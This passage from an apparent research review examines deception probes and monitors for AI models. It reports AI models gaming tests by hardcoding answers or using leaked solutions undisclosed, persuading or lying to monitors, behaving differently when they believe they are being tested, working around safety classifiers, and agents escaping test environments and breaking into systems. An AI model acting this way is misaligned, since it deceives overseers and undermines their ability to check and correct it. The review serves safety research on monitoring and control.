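*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes a similar review of the newer Mythos 5.2, with numerical scores. An investigator with interpretability tools reads transcripts from automated tests, and a judge rates how strongly the readings connect an internal state to something the model did. In 43% of the transcripts, the readings linked the model's belief that it was being tested to a substantive choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates how this belief changes the model's behaviour. If a model behaves differently in tests, a deception probe's measured error rates may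 also be unreliable.

Anthropic uses a language model to review the work its models do as agents inside the company. This monitoring found Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it covered. OpenAI also estimated deception in ChatGPT traffic by having a language model read GPT-5.4's reasoning.

The paper on Gemini's probes and the paper and announcement on Constitutional Classifiers++ don't describe any live response to an alarm about truthfulness or deception. The sections of Anthropic's system card on cyber safeguards, honesty tests and model internals don't describe one either. A developer may run such a check without publishing it. FAR.AI's deception team suspects that AI companies have unpublished evidence about how well their monitors work, and asks them to share it. The team also wants to know whether speed, accuracy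 or the false positive rate matters most to a company deciding whether to use a lie detector.

### The case for deception probes

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, thinks lie detection is mainly useful for making tests before release trustworthy. In *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, its team worry that a model could deceive its testers, pass, and then do harm once deployed, for example by corrupting the training data of later models. A reliable lie detector would let developers find such a model, change the training and test again. The team would also use lie detectors during deployment as an extra safeguard for models that are not yet fully trusted, but they consider it risky to deploy an untrusted model with only a lie detector to prevent harm.

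They argue for reading activations partly because text monitors have weaknesses, which they demonstrated with three model organisms. The first judged the safety of transcripts accurately but always approved its own transcripts that helped with biological weapons. The second cheated on a programming problem by hardcoding the expected answer, then justified this so persuasively that a small monitor accepted it despite a warning about that exact trick. The third had a secret goal of using the word "incidentally" in answers about physics, and convincingly denied this when a monitor questioned it.

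The team built the models to fail in these ways, so these examples show that each failure is possible, not that it is common. Still, a linear probe can't collude with the model it monitors or be persuaded by an argument, though it can be misled in other ways. For example, long role-plays reversed the ratings of Lampinen and colleagues' truthfulness probe.

By October 2026, another FAR.AI team, Hollinsworth and colleagues, had a more urgent reason to monitor deployed agents. They cite recent incidents in which agents escaped from their test environments, broke into the systems of companies and governments, and tried to mislead people. They suspect that cost kept developers from running strong text monitors on these agents. They also expect written reasoning to become less reliable as evidence, partly because of accidental pressure on it during training. They therefore present probes as a much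 cheaper alternative to text monitors.

### The weak hope and the strong hope

The UK AI Security Institute's "weak hope" is that a lie detector can serve as one audit tool among several. Its "strong hope" is that a detector can meet a much higher standard, such as establishing with at least 95% confidence that a model does not believe it has a particular goal.

Cooney and colleagues give reasons to settle for the weak hope and reasons to pursue the stronger one. In favour of the weak hope, an audit aims to prevent harmful behaviour, whatever the model believes. A model could also have a harmful goal without being aware enough of it to report it, and then even a perfect lie detector would find nothing. In favour of the stronger hope, a model probably has to know its own goal to pursue a careful plan across many conversations. Also, one dangerous action might be a mistake that won't happen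 again, but evidence that the model had a harmful goal is a reason to expect more dangerous actions.

A simple calculation shows what the strong hope requires. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden goal that it would lie about. A tester asks about the goal, the model denies it, and the detector raises no alarm. The chance that the model has the goal is then:

0.2(1 − t) / (0.2(1 − t) + 0.8(1 − f))

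A detector that catches 31% of such lies at a 1% false positive rate lowers the chance from 20% to 15%. Those rates correspond to the best balanced accuracy that the institute's probes achieved on trained lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe caught 94% at a 3% false positive rate with one pair of model organisms. A detector with those rates lowers the chance to 1.5%, which would meet the 95% standard.

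The second result holds only if the detector works as well on the new model as it did on the model organisms. In June 2026, Cooney and colleagues judged the strong hope to be well out of reach. In results published in October, Hollinsworth and colleagues report that their probes are highly effective in the setting where the institute's had struggled, which weakens one of the reasons for that judgment. But neither team has an example of a highly capable model that learned to lie without researchers intending it, so no one knows whether the error rates would be the same for such a model. The institute's team also did not test its detectors on models trained to defeat them, and considers this an important next step.

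The weak hope doesn't depend on any one detector being right. An auditor can use a probe to choose which conversations to read, and then look for evidence that would be convincing without the probe.

### Monitoring reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a high score in training or testing without doing the intended task, for instance by writing code that recognises the tests. It often involves deception, because the model presents the cheat as a real solution. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite two 2026 studies, by Taufeeque and colleagues and by Bergen and colleagues, in which probes detected reward hacking in programming tasks. Probes can also detect it from a monitoring model's activations, as in *A False Average*.

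Programming is a good place to start using probes to detect a model's misconduct, because the operator can check an alarm without depending on what the model believed. The system can run tests that the model has never seen, or ask a programmer to read the code. These checks are less conclusive for subtle cheating, since a model can misrepresent how it found a solution that passes every hidden test. When Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 programming tasks with the solution left somewhere in the files, the model used a leaked answer without saying so 70.1% of the time.

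The table compares deployed systems, pre-release reviews and proposals. The error rates come from very different tests, so they can't be used to rank the systems.

| System | Signal | Timing | Response | Published error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini misuse probes (in service) | Requests for misuse | Before the answer | Not specified | In cyberattack tests, 0.7% false alarms on ordinary short requests and 8.6% misses on plain attacks |
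| Constitutional Classifiers++ (in service) | Help with weapons | While Claude writes | Second classifier, then refusal | 0.05% of traffic refused; one serious attack in 198,000 attempts |
| Claude Fable 5.1 cyber safeguards (in service) | Help with cyberattacks | During the conversation | Second model, then a block or a switch to Claude Opus 4.8 | Near-complete detection in Anthropic's own coverage test |
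| Anthropic's translated activations (before release) | Gaps between internal state and text | After behavioural monitoring flags a transcript | Human review | None given |
| Obeso and colleagues' probe (research) | Invented names, dates and citations | While the model writes | Replace the answer with "I don't know" | Removed 83% of wrong answers and 55% of correct ones |
| FAR.AI's probes (research) | Knowing falsehoods by agents | After each step | Alarm to the operator | 73% of sabotage steps detected at 1% false positives, for one agent |
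| UK AI Security Institute's probe (research) | Lying | After a follow-up question | Evidence for an audit | Balanced accuracy of 0.81 on prompted lies and 0.65 on trained ones |
| *A False Average* (research) | Disguised cheating in code | After the program is written | None tested | AUROC of 0.94 and 0.98 |

### What carries over from misuse probes

The first stage would also take little compute when used to detect factual errors. The second stage takes more, and the total depends on how often the first stage calls it. Constitutional Classifiers++ escalates 5.5% of traffic. A probe for factual errors with a 73.2% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate would escalate 15.4% of answers if a fifth of them contained an error, almost three times as much. Each escalated case could also take more work, because checking an answer against sources requires several searches, while the misuse classifier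 only has to read the exchange.

Combining scores carries over too, as long as the second stage has relevant evidence. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores agreed less closely with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. This suggests that the probe and the classifier make different mistakes, so each can correct some of the other's. The same should be true of a truthfulness probe and a model that searches for sources. But if the model lies about its own beliefs, the text classifier may have no relevant evidence, and giving its score a weight of 0.45 would then mostly add noise.

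A training method from the same system would help a truthfulness probe that can stop an answer midway. The labels describe a whole exchange, but the probe scores every token. If two exchanges begin identically and only one becomes harmful, ordinary training pushes the score for their shared opening towards 0.5, although the opening is harmless. The researchers therefore give each position t in the text this weight in the training loss:

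weight = e^(z_t / τ) / Σ e^(z_s / τ)

Here z_t is the raw score at position t, averaged over the last 16 tokens, and the sum runs over all positions s. The parameter τ controls how sharply the weights differ. With τ = 1 and two positions that score −3 and 3, the second gets 99.8% of the weight. The probe can then score the opening as harmless with almost no penalty. A label such as "this answer contains an error" raises the same difficulty, because the sentences before the error may all be true.

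Results from misuse systems also suggest that operators should calibrate on their own traffic. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of two designs so that each refused 0.1% of conversations in a public dataset. On Anthropic's traffic, one refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%, a nearly twofold difference. Both refused less often than on the public data, but on another service they could refuse more often.

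### What does not carry over

Labels for misuse are much easier to produce than labels for factual error or lying. Anthropic starts from a written "constitution" of rules. For example, Claude may help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemical weapons. Language models then write training examples to fit the rules. The label depends only on the text, so the same examples can be used for any model. Labeling a factual error requires a reliable source, and labeling a lie requires evidence of what the particular model believed.

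Hollinsworth and colleagues' labels also work for any competent model, but this makes their dataset less realistic. Only 5.5% of the transcripts include written reasoning, nearly all the transcripts came from models other than the one being tested, and most of the situations are artificial. Realistic examples are also hard to build. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of model organisms that other researchers had trained to hide something, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

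The best response to an alarm depends partly on how common the problem is. Requests for help with weapons are so rare that Anthropic can refuse every confirmed case and still answer 99.95% of queries. If a fifth of answers contain a factual error, a system that refused every confirmed case would refuse about one answer in seven, even if its second stage made no mistakes. Factual alarms therefore call for more warnings, source checks and corrections to single claims. Lies may be as rare as misuse. If so, refusing every confirmed lie would block few answers, but most of the probe's alarms would be false, and the second stage would have to find evidence of what the model believed.

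Reviewers can also tell whether a misuse safeguard has failed. Anthropic can pay outsiders to attack its system because a grader can compare the answer they obtain with one from an unguarded model and count the dangerous details. A similar contest for a safeguard against lying would require a model whose beliefs someone had already established by other means.
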